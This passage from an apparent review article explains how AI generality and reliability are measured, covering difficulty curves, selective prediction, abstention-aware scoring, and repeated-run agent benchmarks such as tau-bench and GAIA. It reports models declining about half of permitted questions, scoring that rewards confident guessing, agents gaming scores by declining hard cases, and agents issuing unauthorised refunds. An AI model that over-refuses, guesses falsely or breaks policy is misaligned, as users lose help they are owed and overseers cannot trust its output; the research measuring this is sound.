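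The variance also depends on how the examiner groups the items. Both agents answer 15 of the 24 items correctly, so their variances across single items are identical. Grouping the items by subject would reveal the steady agent's blind spot, but unlike the difficulty curve, it requires the examiner to know in advance which subjects to look for.

### Results for people, animals and programs

Hernández-Orallo and colleagues applied the measure to data from people, other animals and AI systems. In one test, 496 people solved 23 mazes by finding a route that collected as many dots as possible. Each maze's difficulty depended on features such as its size, dot density and number of steps. Mean normalised generality was 0.31, and its correlation with capability was only 0.03. About 13% of people had negative generality, meaning that their successes tended to be on the harder mazes, perhaps because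 their strategies suited only some layouts.

The same data show why generality in an individual differs from the "general factor" that psychologists look for in a population. A general factor exists when people who do well on some tests tend to do well on others. No single factor explained more than 12.3% of the variation in the maze results, yet some individuals were very general.

In another test, 48 people and 12 computer programs tried to continue or complete series of letters. The difficulty scale came from computer science and combined the length and running time of a program that could produce the series. People had a mean generality of 0.45, so a scale designed without reference to human psychology predicted fairly well what people found hard. Two programs built around arithmetic progressions had high capability but lower generality than most people, because they solved some hard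 series that fitted their method and failed on easy series that followed other patterns.

The object recognition data came from humans, macaques and six neural network designs. Each saw a distorted picture for a tenth of a second and then chose which of two objects it had shown. The amount and kind of distortion set the difficulty. Humans had the highest capability and the highest generality, and the two measures correlated at 0.92 across the groups. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues warn that the test design could have produced this correlation. The range of difficulty was small, and the results were averages over groups of very different sizes, with 1,472 humans and five macaques. It is easier to trust the finding that humans and macaques always scored above 60% on the easiest images, while none of the networks did.

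The correlation of 0.92 is an exception. In nine of the paper's 13 analyses, which also covered rats, orangutans, chess programs and video game players, the correlation between generality and capability was between −0.17 and 0.16. We therefore can't infer much about an agent's generality from its capability. *AI Generality and Spearman's Law of Diminishing Returns* (Hernández-Orallo, 2019) had raised the related question of whether the AI methods with the best scores are also the most general.

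People did not always score higher on generality than machines. In a test built from simple artificial environments, a basic learning algorithm had about the same capability as humans but higher generality. The paper's AI systems all date from 2021 or earlier, so the results are better evidence for separating capability from generality than for ranking people against current AI.

### How generality contains a kind of reliability

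If an agent is perfectly general, anyone who knows its capability and a task's difficulty can predict whether it will succeed. The agent can do any task easier than one it has already done. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues also prove that when an agent's success rate falls as difficulty rises, following the S-shaped cumulative curve of a normal distribution, spread equals the standard deviation of that distribution. An agent with a capability of 5 and a spread of 1 then succeeds about 84% of the time at difficulty 4 and 98% at difficulty 3. With the same capability and a spread of 3, the success rates are about 63% and 75%.

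Measuring generality by task difficulty weakens the opposition between breadth and reliability, because an agent that is general in this sense reliably handles the whole range of tasks below its difficulty limit. This kind of generality resembles what the Princeton group calls predictability, except that the prediction is based on the task's difficulty rather than the agent's stated confidence. Like consistent failure, it makes an agent easier to supervise.

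But generality covers only part of what people mean by reliability. An agent that can do only the most trivial tasks still has infinite generality if it never fails on them. A buyer therefore also needs to know the agent's capability.

Spread also doesn't distinguish a system that is erratic on every task from one that is dependable on only some tasks. In the table above, A is erratic on everything and B is 99% dependable on each task it accepts, yet their spreads are almost the same when B's tasks are scattered over the scale. The curve can't show this difference, but it can be found by running individual tasks repeatedly.

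Martínez-Plumed and Hernández-Orallo's earlier formula takes the variance of an agent's scores among tasks of equal difficulty, adds these variances over all difficulties, and defines generality as 1 divided by the total. If the scores are success rates, A has no variance at any difficulty, so its generality is infinite, whereas its normalised generality under the 2021 formula is 0. The earlier formula measures only how consistently an agent performs on equally hard tasks, while the 2021 formula also requires it to succeed on the easy ones. The 2021 formula is closer to what a manager needs, since an agent that fails 40% of the time on every task is hard to rely on.

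### A formula that ranks stronger agents as less general

Dhar and colleagues, whose case for breadth appeared earlier, use difficulty curves in the formal part of their argument. They point out that two models can have the same mean when one fails only on trivial tasks and the other only on the hardest ones. A good evaluation should distinguish them, so it must depend on the shape of the curve. They then define generality as 1/S, and say in a footnote that their formulation follows the 2021 work. But their spread is a different quantity:

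S² = ∫ (h − h̄)²·ψ(h) dh

Here h̄ is the average difficulty of the tasks the model succeeds at. The formula measures how far successes lie from h̄, whereas the 2021 formula measures how far they depart from a clean step starting at zero. For a model that succeeds at everything up to difficulty c, h̄ is c/2 and S² is c³/12, so the spread grows with capability.

| Tasks at which the model succeeds | Capability | Spread, 2021 formula | Spread, Dhar and colleagues |
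|---|---|---|---|
| Everything up to difficulty 2 | 2 | 0 | 0.82 |
| Everything up to difficulty 10 | 10 | 0 | 9.13 |
| Only tasks between difficulty 9 and 10 | 1 | 4.24 | 0.29 |

Under Dhar and colleagues' formula, the model that can do everything up to difficulty 10 scores as less general than the one that succeeds only up to 2. The model that succeeds only on the hardest tenth of the scale scores as the most general of the three, the reverse of what they intend. They describe a small spread as success on the easier tasks followed by a clean decline, which is true under the 2021 formula. Their argument against relying on the mean still holds, but the 2021 formula is the better way to apply it.

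### Dependence on the difficulty scale

Every result of this kind depends on the measure of difficulty. For example, Hernández-Orallo and colleagues analysed 419 programs that sort iris flowers into three species. On one scale, a flower was difficult if many of the ten flowers most similar to it belonged to other species. On another, it was difficult if a decision tree needed many steps to classify it. Switching from the first scale to the second, with the same programs and flowers, changed the correlation between generality and capability from −0.32 to 0.11 and made a different program the most general.

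A scale based on human difficulty may not suit AI. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi et al., 2025) notes that language models could solve very challenging college-level mathematics problems while struggling with some basic arithmetic. Such a model has a large spread on a human scale. The model could be a specialist, or the scale could put the tasks in the wrong order for it. The same doubt applies to human working time, which is the scale used for time horizons, and to any index of jaggedness that compares AI with people.

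Evaluators can instead measure a task's difficulty by how few AI systems succeed at it. The scale then changes whenever someone adds or removes a system. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues warn that adding many copies of one odd specialist to a population can make the ordinary agents look like the special ones. A difficulty scale is informative only if it is independent of the results it is used to explain. Basing difficulty on the agent's own results would be worse still, because a narrow specialist's failures would all count as hard tasks and it would look perfectly general.

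### Scales built to predict AI performance

Zhou and colleagues tried to build such scales by writing rubrics for 18 demands that a question can make on a model, including logical reasoning, understanding other people's beliefs, and knowledge of the natural sciences. Each rubric describes levels from 0 to "5 or above" and gives three example questions per level. GPT-4o, a language model, then rated 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks on every scale. Five people rated a sample of the questions and agreed on a level for each. Their agreed ratings correlated with GPT-4o's at between 0.75 and 0.94, depending on the scale.

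A model's ability on a scale is the level at which it succeeds half the time. To estimate it, Zhou and colleagues use only questions that place no higher demand on any other scale. Llama-3.1-405B, for example, had an ability of 4.3 in knowledge of the natural sciences and answered 62% of the relevant questions correctly. Repeating the hardest of those questions 500 times would lower the model's accuracy to below 40% but leave its ability at 4.3. Unlike breadth on a benchmark, ability doesn't depend on how many easy and hard questions the designer included.

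The strongest evidence for the scales is that they help predict which questions a model will answer correctly. For each of 15 models, Zhou and colleagues trained a simple statistical predictor on each question's 18 ratings and a measure of how hard its answer was to guess. They scored each predictor by the chance that it rates a question the model gets right above one the model gets wrong. Random predictions score 0.5, as do predictions based on the model's average accuracy, because they assign the same probability to every question.

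On questions from familiar tasks, the predictor scored 0.84, the same as a language model fine-tuned to make these predictions. On tasks missing from its training data, it scored 0.81, against 0.79 for the language model. On entirely new benchmarks, its score fell to 0.75, with the largest drops for models that reason at length before answering, while the rival methods' scores fell much further. These figures come from the March 2025 preprint. *Nature* published a later version in 2026, according to AlphaGalileo's *ADeLe predicts the success of AI*.

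The predictor does much better than chance on unfamiliar benchmarks, so difficulty that people can understand explains a good part of where language models fail. The drop from 0.84 to 0.75 suggests that it explains less in new settings, which is where a buyer would most want a forecast. The strongest of the 15 models was OpenAI's o1, which is far behind current systems, and even in 2025 there were too few questions at level 5 to test the best models properly. The scales have no upper limit, so researchers can add harder questions without rescoring old models, but someone has to write them. The questions were all text, and few required a model to act over many steps, so the evidence for agents is weaker.

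Rubrics fix difficulty in advance, so a new model's results don't change the scale. *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (2026) explains that test designers normally calculate a question's difficulty from the results of the people who answer it. The rubrics themselves still depend on human judgement. *Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks* (2026) rates jobs in a similar way, with level 1 as a demand that most adults could meet and level 5 as one that only a small minority could.

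That paper also warns that level 4 on one scale is not equivalent to level 4 on another. The difficulty of a memory test, for example, can't be compared directly with the difficulty of a test of understanding other people. Without a common unit, an evaluator can't place all tasks on one axis and calculate a single generality score from these scales. The scales instead give a profile of abilities, and anyone who wants one number has to decide how to weight them.

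### Skills and the ability to acquire them

François Chollet, who created the ARC puzzles, made a more basic objection in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), arguing that having a wide range of skills is not the same as being able to acquire new ones. Developers can give a system skill at almost any task by building in knowledge or supplying enough training data. Chollet therefore defined intelligence as how efficiently a system turns limited knowledge and experience into new skills. Two agents could have identical difficulty curves even if one needed a million examples of each kind of task and the other needed ten.

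Legg and Hutter's definition partly answers this, because an agent has to discover how each environment works while earning rewards there, and a slow learner earns less. But it doesn't penalise an agent for knowledge its designers built in. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues accept the distinction. Their experiments measured only skills the agents already had, and they suggest applying the same curves to learning tasks, with difficulty depending on how much training and help the agent receives. This would be a large project, because some skills depend on others; for example, an animal can't learn to find food until it can recognise it.

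The objection matters more for some uses than for others. A company that needs refunds processed has little reason to care how many examples the agent learned from. But if the company expects its work to change every few months, a list of the agent's present skills is weaker evidence, and the company should also test how quickly the agent learns a task that neither its developer nor its training data has covered.

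## Agents that decline tasks: the share attempted against the share correct

An agent that meets a task beyond its abilities can try anyway or decline. In the earlier comparison, agent B declined 60 of its 100 tasks and succeeded 99% of the time on the rest, but the comparison didn't cover how it chose which tasks to decline. Research on selective prediction studies this problem using systems that answer only when their confidence passes a threshold. A higher threshold generally means fewer errors but also fewer attempts. Most of the evidence concerns single answers to questions, and declining is harder to judge when an agent has already started to act.

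### Choosing a threshold

*Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (Geifman and El-Yaniv, 2017) describes a selective classifier as a pair of functions, one that produces an answer and one that determines whether to release it or return "don't know". The paper calls the share of questions attempted "coverage" and the error rate on those questions "selective risk". A risk-coverage curve plots selective risk against coverage. Both this paper and *SelectiveNet* (2019) credit the framework to El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010), though work on classifiers that can reject a case goes back to the 1950s.

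Suppose a model has a confidence score for its answer to each of ten questions:

| Question | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence | 95% | 90% | 85% | 80% | 70% | 65% | 55% | 45% | 30% | 20% |
| Answer | right | right | right | right | wrong | right | wrong | right | wrong | wrong |

Raising the threshold gives these results:

| Threshold | Attempted | Right | Wrong | Accuracy on attempted questions |
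|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 6 | 4 | 60% |
| 40% | 8 | 6 | 2 | 75% |
| 60% | 6 | 5 | 1 | 83% |
| 75% | 4 | 4 | 0 | 100% |

A threshold of 40% removes only wrong answers. Higher thresholds also remove right answers. At 75%, the model makes no mistakes but answers four questions correctly instead of six. On the risk-coverage curve, risk falls from 40% at full coverage to zero at 40% coverage.

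*Deep Neural Network Benchmarks for Selective Classification* (2024) describes two ways to pick a point on the curve. A user can fix the highest acceptable error rate and maximise coverage, or fix the lowest acceptable coverage and minimise errors. A refund desk would probably start from the error rate, and a helpline that must handle most of its callers would start from coverage. A user could also assign a penalty to each error and each refusal, but Geifman and El-Yaniv point out how hard that would be for an autopilot that can hand control back to the driver.

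Their own method sets a target error rate, then searches for a confidence threshold that meets it while keeping coverage high. It ranks a set of labelled examples by a trained classifier's confidence. At each candidate threshold, it calculates an upper limit on the true error rate from the number of observed mistakes, and it accepts the threshold only if that limit is below the target. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, the classifier was right about 93.5% of the time. To guarantee an error rate of at most 1%, it had to decline about 21% of the images, and its error rate on the new images it answered was 0.92%. The guarantee holds with 99.9% probability, but only if future cases come from the same source as the examples. An agent that receives a new kind of request has no such guarantee, which is one more reason to state its operational domain.

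### When declining gains nothing

Declining questions raises the model's accuracy in the ten-question example because most of the right answers have high confidence scores. If the scores were unrelated to correctness, accuracy would average about 60% at every threshold, and declining six questions would reduce the expected number of right answers from 6 to 2.4 without making the model more reliable. If the model were most confident when it was wrong, a strict threshold would make it less reliable.

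Geifman and El-Yaniv's results show how much the confidence score matters. They tested one image classifier with two scores, each time having it answer 60% of the images in ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. The tests differed only in which images the classifier declined. The error rate was 10% when the score was the classifier's highest output, and more than 20% when the score was based on how much the output varied as they randomly switched off parts of the network.

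For this purpose, confidence scores only have to rank right answers above wrong ones. If every score in the example were halved, a threshold of 37.5% would select the same four questions as 75% does now. An overconfident model can therefore have an excellent risk-coverage curve. But setting the threshold according to how harmful an error would be requires scores that match actual success rates. Experiments on agents have measured how closely the two match.

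### Why ordinary scoring rewards guessing

Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model therefore maximizes its expected score by always guessing, since even a random guess at someone's birthday has a 1 in 365 chance of earning the point. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that this scoring is one reason language models hallucinate, or produce plausible falsehoods. They examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for admitting uncertainty. The tenth, WildBench, might give some, but its rubric could still rank "I don't know" below an answer rated as fair despite factual errors.

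Their remedy is to tell the model that a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points, where t is a chosen confidence level between 0 and 1. The expected score of an answer is then

p − (1 − p) · t/(1 − t).

Multiplying by 1 − t gives p(1 − t) − (1 − p)t = p − t. Answering therefore beats declining exactly when p is above t, the break-even confidence. The penalty is 1 point for t = 50%, 3 points for 75% and 9 points for 90%. (The 2025 paper misprints the penalty for 75% as 2.) With a penalty of 3, answering all ten questions in the example gives a score of 6 − 12 = −6, and answering only the four with the highest confidence gives 4.

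The arithmetic is beyond dispute, but it is less certain that benchmark scoring is a major cause of hallucination, because that depends on how closely developers train their models towards leaderboards. Some developers accept lower accuracy in exchange for fewer errors, as OpenAI's models show.

### Two models with similar accuracy

SimpleQA is a set of 4,326 short factual questions, with separate grades for right, wrong and "not attempted". According to OpenAI's *Introducing SimpleQA*, an ideal model answers as many questions as possible correctly while keeping wrong answers to a minimum. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a post that accompanied the Kalai paper, compares two of the company's models:

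| Result on SimpleQA | o4-mini | gpt-5-thinking-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 24% | 22% |
| Wrong | 75% | 26% |
| Declined | 1% | 52% |
| Right, as a share of attempted questions | 24% | 46% |

The older o4-mini scores two points higher on accuracy than gpt-5-thinking-mini but gives almost three times as many wrong answers. If the penalty for a wrong answer is more than about 4% of the credit for a right one, gpt-5-thinking-mini scores higher overall.

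Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) ran both models again in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, which helps to show whether the newer model, GPT-5-mini, declined the right questions. GPT-5-mini got 16.0% right and 20.8% wrong and declined 63.2%, while o4-mini got 20.6% right and 76.8% wrong. When the instructions told both models to make their best guess, GPT-5-mini got 21.8% right and o4-mini 20.2%. GPT-5-mini's accuracy was lower in the first test because it declined more questions, not because it could answer fewer correctly.

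These figures also allow a rough check on GPT-5-mini's confidence. When told to guess, it attempted an additional 62% or so of the question set and gained about 6 percentage points of right answers. It was therefore right on roughly 9% of the questions it would otherwise have declined, compared with 43% of those it had chosen to answer. The 9% estimate assumes that the instruction to guess didn't much change its answers to the other questions, but the gap is wide enough to show that it tended to decline questions it was less likely to get right.

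The 2026 paper also tested a simple safeguard in which the model answers a question twice and declines if the two answers disagree. Without any stated penalty, the safeguard lowered the accuracy of all four models tested, with Grok 4 falling from 49% to 36%. With a penalty of 1 for each wrong answer, the safeguard raised Grok 4's score from 0.02 to 0.21. A developer looking only at accuracy would have rejected the safeguard, even though it made the model's answers more dependable.

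Stating the penalty in the question led the models to decline more often, though not often enough. At penalties of 3 and 9, all four models scored below zero without the safeguard, so each would have scored higher by declining every question. Those models date from 2025, and newer ones may adjust better. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that real users rarely state a confidence threshold. A model usually has to infer from context that inventing the meaning of an acronym does less harm than overstating how much weight a lift can carry.

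### An index that penalises wrong answers

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, publishes a benchmark that subtracts points for wrong answers but not for declining. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, introduced it with 6,000 questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software engineering. The models have no search tools, and their instructions are to answer only if confident. The score is

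100 · (c − i)/(c + p + i + a),

where c is the number of correct answers, p partially correct, i incorrect and a declined. The penalty for a wrong answer is 1, so the break-even confidence is 50%.

In the first results, only three of 36 models scored above zero, so a model that declined every question would have ranked fourth with a score of zero. Jackson and colleagues acknowledge this limitation but note that every model attempted at least 42% of the questions.

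| Results | Highest accuracy | Highest score with the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1, November 2025 | Grok 4 and GPT-5, 39% | Claude 4.1 Opus, 4.8 |
| Version 1, 2026 | Claude Fable 5.1, 67% | GPT-6 Astra, 44 |
| Version 1.1, since October 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2, 79% | Claude Fable 5.2, 67 |

Claude 4.1 Opus had an accuracy of 36% in 2025 but ranked first because it gave fewer wrong answers than the two more accurate models. The 2026 reversal in Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* was narrow, with Claude Fable 5.1 only one point behind GPT-6 Astra. In the latest version, *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, one model leads on both measures. Version 1.1 has 3,000 questions and leaves out those that had become too easy, so its scores aren't comparable with the older ones.

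An accuracy of 79% and a score of 67 imply that Claude Fable 5.2 answers about 12% of the questions wrongly. Its score would stay above zero until the penalty for a wrong answer was between six and seven times the credit for a right one. At a penalty of 9 it would score about −29, unless it declined more questions in response. A lead at a penalty of 1 is therefore weak evidence about work in which mistakes are very harmful.

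Artificial Analysis also reports a "hallucination rate", i/(p + i + a), which is the share of wrong answers among the questions a model didn't get right. Models rank very differently on this measure. Two versions of Gemini 4 have the lowest rate, at 4%, followed by LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, at 8%. A model that knows little can do well here by declining nearly every question.

The rate can also rise when a model improves. Suppose a model gets 79 questions right and 12 wrong and declines 9. Its hallucination rate is 12/21, or 57%. If it learns the answer to one question that it used to decline, the rate rises to 12/20, or 60%, although it makes no more mistakes. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* gives accuracy a weight of 10% and the non-hallucination rate a weight of 5% in the company's overall Intelligence Index. The extra right answer therefore adds 0.10 points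 to the index through accuracy and removes 0.14 through the non-hallucination rate, so the overall score falls slightly. The penalised score doesn't have this flaw, because a new right answer always raises it.

### Agents that stop partway

When a question-answering model declines, the user gets no answer, but nothing else changes. An agent may have already changed something by the time it finds that it can't finish a task. Suppose a customer asks an agent to move a flight to another day within a price limit. The agent cancels the old ticket, finds that every replacement is too expensive, and stops. The customer now has no ticket, but a results table would record the task as "declined", just as if the agent had refused at the start.

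The confidence an agent needs therefore changes as it works. Let success be worth 1 and failure −c, as before, and let d be the cost of the state in which the agent leaves things if it stops. Continuing is better than stopping when p − (1 − p)c is greater than −d, or

p > (c − d)/(1 + c).

Before the agent has done anything, d is zero, so with c = 3 it should start only if its chance of success is above 75%. If losing the ticket makes d equal to 2, the threshold after the cancellation is only 25%. The agent should be most cautious just before a step it can't undo, and a tester who applied one threshold to the whole run would misjudge the agent. Useful partial work, such as half a contract that a lawyer can finish, makes d negative and stopping more attractive.

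It is also hard to tell whether the agent was right to stop. A tester can tell a question-answering model to guess, then count how many of its refusals were unnecessary. For an agent, the tester would have to restore the environment to its state when the agent stopped, then run the agent repeatedly from there without the option to stop. This is possible in a simulated booking system but not in a live one.

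The labels "success", "failure" and "declined" don't fit well when an agent asks for help. An agent that asks which of two customers named Smith should get a refund, and then pays the right one, has completed the task with a few seconds of someone's time. Counting this as a failure gives the agent a reason to guess, while counting it as a full success lets an agent earn a perfect score by asking about every step. The tester can avoid both problems by deducting points for each interruption, though the right deduction depends on the workplace.

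Current agent benchmarks have different rules for abandoning a task, as the Artificial Analysis methodology shows. AA-Briefcase, which simulates business projects lasting several weeks, gives the agent a tool for abandoning a task. The instructions allow its use only when the work is impossible, for instance because a required file is missing, and not "to escape difficulty." The agent can't ask the user questions during the task. The benchmark can therefore test whether an agent recognises an impossible task, but it gives little information about whether the agent knows its own limits or when to ask for help. GDPval-AA, which covers tasks from 44 occupations, lets a model abandon a task it doesn't believe it can complete.

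AutomationBench-AA runs office workflows in simulated business software and checks the final state against objectives, which the agent must make true, and guardrails, which are true at the start and must stay true. An agent that breaks a guardrail scores zero. Otherwise, its score is the percentage of objectives it has met, so an agent that completes six of ten and then stops without breaking a guardrail scores 60%. This is sensible when each objective is valuable on its own. In the flight change example, however, an agent that only cancelled the old ticket could earn half the credit unless a guardrail covered that case.

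The scoring also gives agents some reason to gamble. Doing nothing and doing damage both score zero, so an agent that has met no objectives can't lower its score by taking a risk. SWE-bench has the same weakness in software engineering. As Kalai and colleagues point out, it gives an incorrect patch the same score as an admission of doubt, although a reviewer might merge the patch. An honest refusal can rank above a harmful failure only if the benchmark scores the failure below zero or gives credit for stopping.

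### Whether a declined task is a failure

The obvious objection to rewarding refusals is that a declined task is still not done. A customer who asks for a refund goes without it whether the agent fails or refuses, and measures of breadth count the two the same at any required level of reliability. *KGHaluBench* (2026), a test of factual knowledge, found that GPT-5-Mini declined 49.67% of its questions and GPT-oss-20B declined 55.93%, and warns that declining this often can severely limit a model's usefulness.

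Supporters of declining reply that an unnoticed error can do more harm than a refusal, because a person may act on a wrong answer but can look elsewhere at once after a refusal. *KGHaluBench* offers an example in their favour. Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B both gave correct descriptions for 38.80% of the items, but Llama gave false ones for 30.00% and Gemma for 58.67%, because Llama declined more often.

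As with agents A and B, the better choice depends on how much harm a failure does. GPT-5-mini's extra guesses on SimpleQA produced almost ten wrong answers for each right one. A researcher who can check each answer in seconds might still want those guesses, but someone who will copy answers into a report without checking them is better off with "I don't know".

*When Should LLMs Abstain?* (2026) does not treat lower coverage as a failure unless the error rate is reported with it. A low error rate should likewise be reported with coverage, since a developer can achieve one by having an agent decline hard cases. Developers can also make refusals more helpful. *KGHaluBench* recommends that a model explain where to find reliable information when it declines. An agent could leave a note of what it has changed, what remains and why it stopped, so that the person taking over doesn't have to start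 again.

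## Experiments that run the same task many times

A single run shows whether an agent succeeded at a task that time, but not how often it would succeed. Most agent benchmarks still report only one run per task. Yao, Shinn and colleagues designed tau-bench (2024), which simulates customer service, to test whether an agent can do the same task repeatedly.

### Tau-bench and its successors

In tau-bench, the agent works for a shop or an airline. A language model plays a customer with a particular identity and goal, such as moving to an earlier flight. The agent can look up and change records, and it must follow a written policy on matters such as refunds and fees. When the conversation ends, a program compares the database with the correct final state. The original release had 115 retail and 50 airline tasks, according to systems-analysis.ru's *Τ bench*.

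The benchmark reports pass^k, or success in all k runs. If an agent succeeds in s of n runs of a task, the estimate is

C(s, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs from n. The matching estimate of pass@k is 1 − C(n − s, k)/C(n, k). With six successes in eight runs, pass^4 is 15/70, or 21%, while pass@4 is 100%, because any four of the runs include at least two successes.

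Early scores fell steeply as k rose. GPT-4o, then one of the strongest models, succeeded less than half the time on average, and its pass^8 on the retail tasks was below 25%. Some of the inconsistency may have come from the simulated customer, which can word its messages differently in each run. This variation is realistic, but it means the score reflects more than the agent's own randomness.

Tau²-bench (2025) added a telecoms domain in which the agent has to work with a customer who can also use tools to change things. The third version, from March 2026, added voice conversations and banking tasks that require the agent to find information. It also fixed more than 75 tasks, according to Future AGI's *tau bench explained*. Some of these had listed incorrect actions as the expected ones or set impossible constraints. Even a perfect agent would fail such tasks every time, so the errors lowered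 both mean success and pass^k. Comparing the early figures with scores on the corrected tasks would therefore be misleading.

### How the Princeton study tested agents

Rabanser and colleagues used repeated runs to measure the four parts of their definition of reliability: consistency, robustness, predictability and safety. The final version of their paper, from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, covers 15 models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released between March 2024 and May 2026. Each model attempted airline tasks from tau-bench and 165 tasks from GAIA, a benchmark for general assistants. GAIA's questions are conceptually simple, and people typically get more than 90% of them right, but answering them may require searching the web, doing calculations or reading an attached file. The hardest questions take six or more steps.

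The main results include only 26 of tau-bench's 50 airline tasks, because other researchers had found errors in the remaining 24. Princeton's *Provider* page for Google lists Gemini 2.5 Pro's success rate as 52.8% on the full set and 71.8% on the 26 verified tasks. The model's predictability score rises from 0.56 to 0.78, because an agent that is confident in a correct result looks overconfident if the answer key is wrong.

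The protocol was to run each task five times under identical conditions. Rabanser and colleagues set the temperature, which controls how randomly a model chooses its words, to zero for models that allowed it. Some variation remained because of factors such as rounding in parallel calculations and changing server load.

They then altered one condition at a time. GPT-4o wrote five paraphrases of each task in the style of hurried users, with typos and abbreviations. The paraphrases were supposed to keep the meaning, but one of the paper's examples doesn't quite do so. The original question asks for the population of the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands. One paraphrase mentions France and then asks for the population of Paris, so the model no longer has to identify the country or its capital.

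In another condition, the test software made 20% of tool calls go wrong, most often with a timeout or a server error. In the published pseudocode, the software retries the call up to three times, with a 30%, 50% and then 70% chance of recovery, before the agent sees an error. The agent would therefore have to handle a fault in only about 2% of calls (0.2 × 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3), which is a much milder test than handling one in 20%. A further condition changed the format of data and tools, for instance by renaming "flight_number" as "flightNumber" or turning 14:00 into 2:00 PM.

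After finishing a task, each agent reviewed its work and rated its confidence from 0 to 100. GPT-4o checked the records of each run for broken rules, such as an unauthorised cancellation or a refund of the wrong amount.

### From twelve metrics to one score

The formula for outcome consistency given earlier, (2p − 1)², gives a task a score of 1 if all five runs succeed or all five fail, 0.36 if one run differs from the other four, and 0.04 if the split is three to two. The preprint mistakenly combined two ways of estimating variance, so every task with mixed results scored zero, whether the agent succeeded in four of the five runs or only three. Four readers independently reported the mistake, and the conference version corrects it.

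Even the corrected score tends to be too high when there are few runs. An agent that succeeds exactly half the time on every task should score 0, but it averages 0.2 with five runs and 0.33 with three because some runs agree by chance.

The consistency score gives equal weight to outcomes, to the agent's actions and their order, and to the time and money the agent uses. Robustness is the success rate under altered conditions divided by the normal success rate, capped at 1 and averaged over paraphrases, faults and format changes. An agent that drops from 80% to 72% therefore gets the same 0.90 as one that drops from 20% to 18%.

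Predictability is based on the Brier score, a standard measure of forecasts. If c is the agent's stated confidence and y is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, the score is

1 − the average of (c − y)².

An agent that is 90% confident loses 0.01 if it is right and 0.81 if it is wrong.

Overall reliability is the average of consistency, predictability and robustness. Princeton's *GPT-5.5* page for tau-bench lists these scores as 0.839, 0.844 and 0.973 for GPT-5.5, which average to 0.89. Outcome consistency, the component closest to pass^k, makes up only one ninth of the overall score.

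Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of the average because averaging would hide rare disasters. An agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and causes catastrophic harm the other 1% would still score well. They calculate safety by multiplying the chance of a violation by its average severity and subtracting the result from 1, and they recommend treating any decline as a separate warning. GPT-5.5's safety score of 0.96 on tau-bench reflects violations in about 6% of cases, with an average severity of 0.6 out of 1. A manager would want to know both figures, because the violations are infrequent but not trivial. Wrong charges and refunds were the most common violations across all the models.

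### How much more reliable newer agents are

The paper's main finding is that reliability improved only slightly over 24 months of model releases while accuracy, meaning the average success rate, rose steadily. Reliability improved moderately on tau-bench and barely at all on GAIA. Comparing older and newer models from the same company shows the difference, with GPT-5.2's figures coming from Princeton's *GPT-5.2* page:

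| Models | Benchmark | Accuracy | Overall reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash to 3.5 Flash | tau-bench | 59.0% to 80.8% | 0.72 to 0.86 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash to 3.5 Flash | GAIA | 46.7% to 79.2% | 0.74 to 0.84 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro to 3.1 Pro | tau-bench | 71.8% to 82.1% | 0.81 to 0.86 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro to 3.1 Pro | GAIA | 52.5% to 76.2% | 0.78 to 0.82 |
| GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.5 | tau-bench | 60.3% to 79.5% | 0.81 to 0.89 |

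Whether these gains are small depends on how they are measured. The two scales are not directly comparable, because robustness makes up a third of the reliability score and was close to its maximum for most models from the start. It may be fairer to compare how far each score is from perfect. On tau-bench, the newer Flash model roughly halved both its failure rate (from 41% to 19%) and its shortfall in reliability (from 0.28 to 0.14). On GAIA, it cut failures by about 60% but the shortfall by less than 40%. The gap between capability and reliability is therefore clear on GAIA but much less so on tau-bench.

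Rabanser and colleagues suggest that tau-bench's fixed tools and small range of valid actions make reliable behaviour easier, whereas a GAIA agent faces the open web. That is plausible, though they acknowledge that task difficulty or the way they ran the tests could also explain the difference. When they published the first version, they noted that if the trend continued in a straight line, agents would reach 100% reliability in three years. They doubt this projection because they expect going from 99% to 99.9% to be about as hard as going from 90% to 99%.

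### How often results change between runs

The tau-bench results are easier to interpret as counts of tasks. Although the protocol called for five runs of each task, the published scores fit three. GPT-5.5's 79.5% is 62 successes in 78 runs, and no whole number of successes in 130 runs would give that figure. With three runs per task, its outcome consistency of 0.829 means that it succeeded in some runs and failed in others on 5 of the 26 tasks. The older GPT-5.2 had mixed results on 6 tasks, only one more, although its accuracy was 19 points lower.

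Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the study's online dashboard, describes the gap between pass@k and pass^k as substantial for every model. For two runs, the gap can be calculated from the published scores. Pass@2 and pass^2 average to the mean success rate, and the difference between them is half of 1 minus the true outcome consistency. Using the GAIA scores on Princeton's *Benchmark* page and correcting for chance agreement over five runs gives these estimates:

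| Agent on GAIA | Accuracy | Both of two runs succeed, pass^2 | At least one succeeds, pass@2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 79.2% | 74% | 84% |
| GPT-5.5 | 62.8% | 50% | 75% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 52.5% | 44% | 61% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 12.9% | 8% | 18% |

On GAIA, which tests open-ended research, GPT-5.5 solved about three quarters of the tasks in at least one of two attempts, but only half in both. On tau-bench, which tests structured customer service, the figures were about 86% and 73%. The same model can thus look erratic on one kind of task and fairly steady on another.

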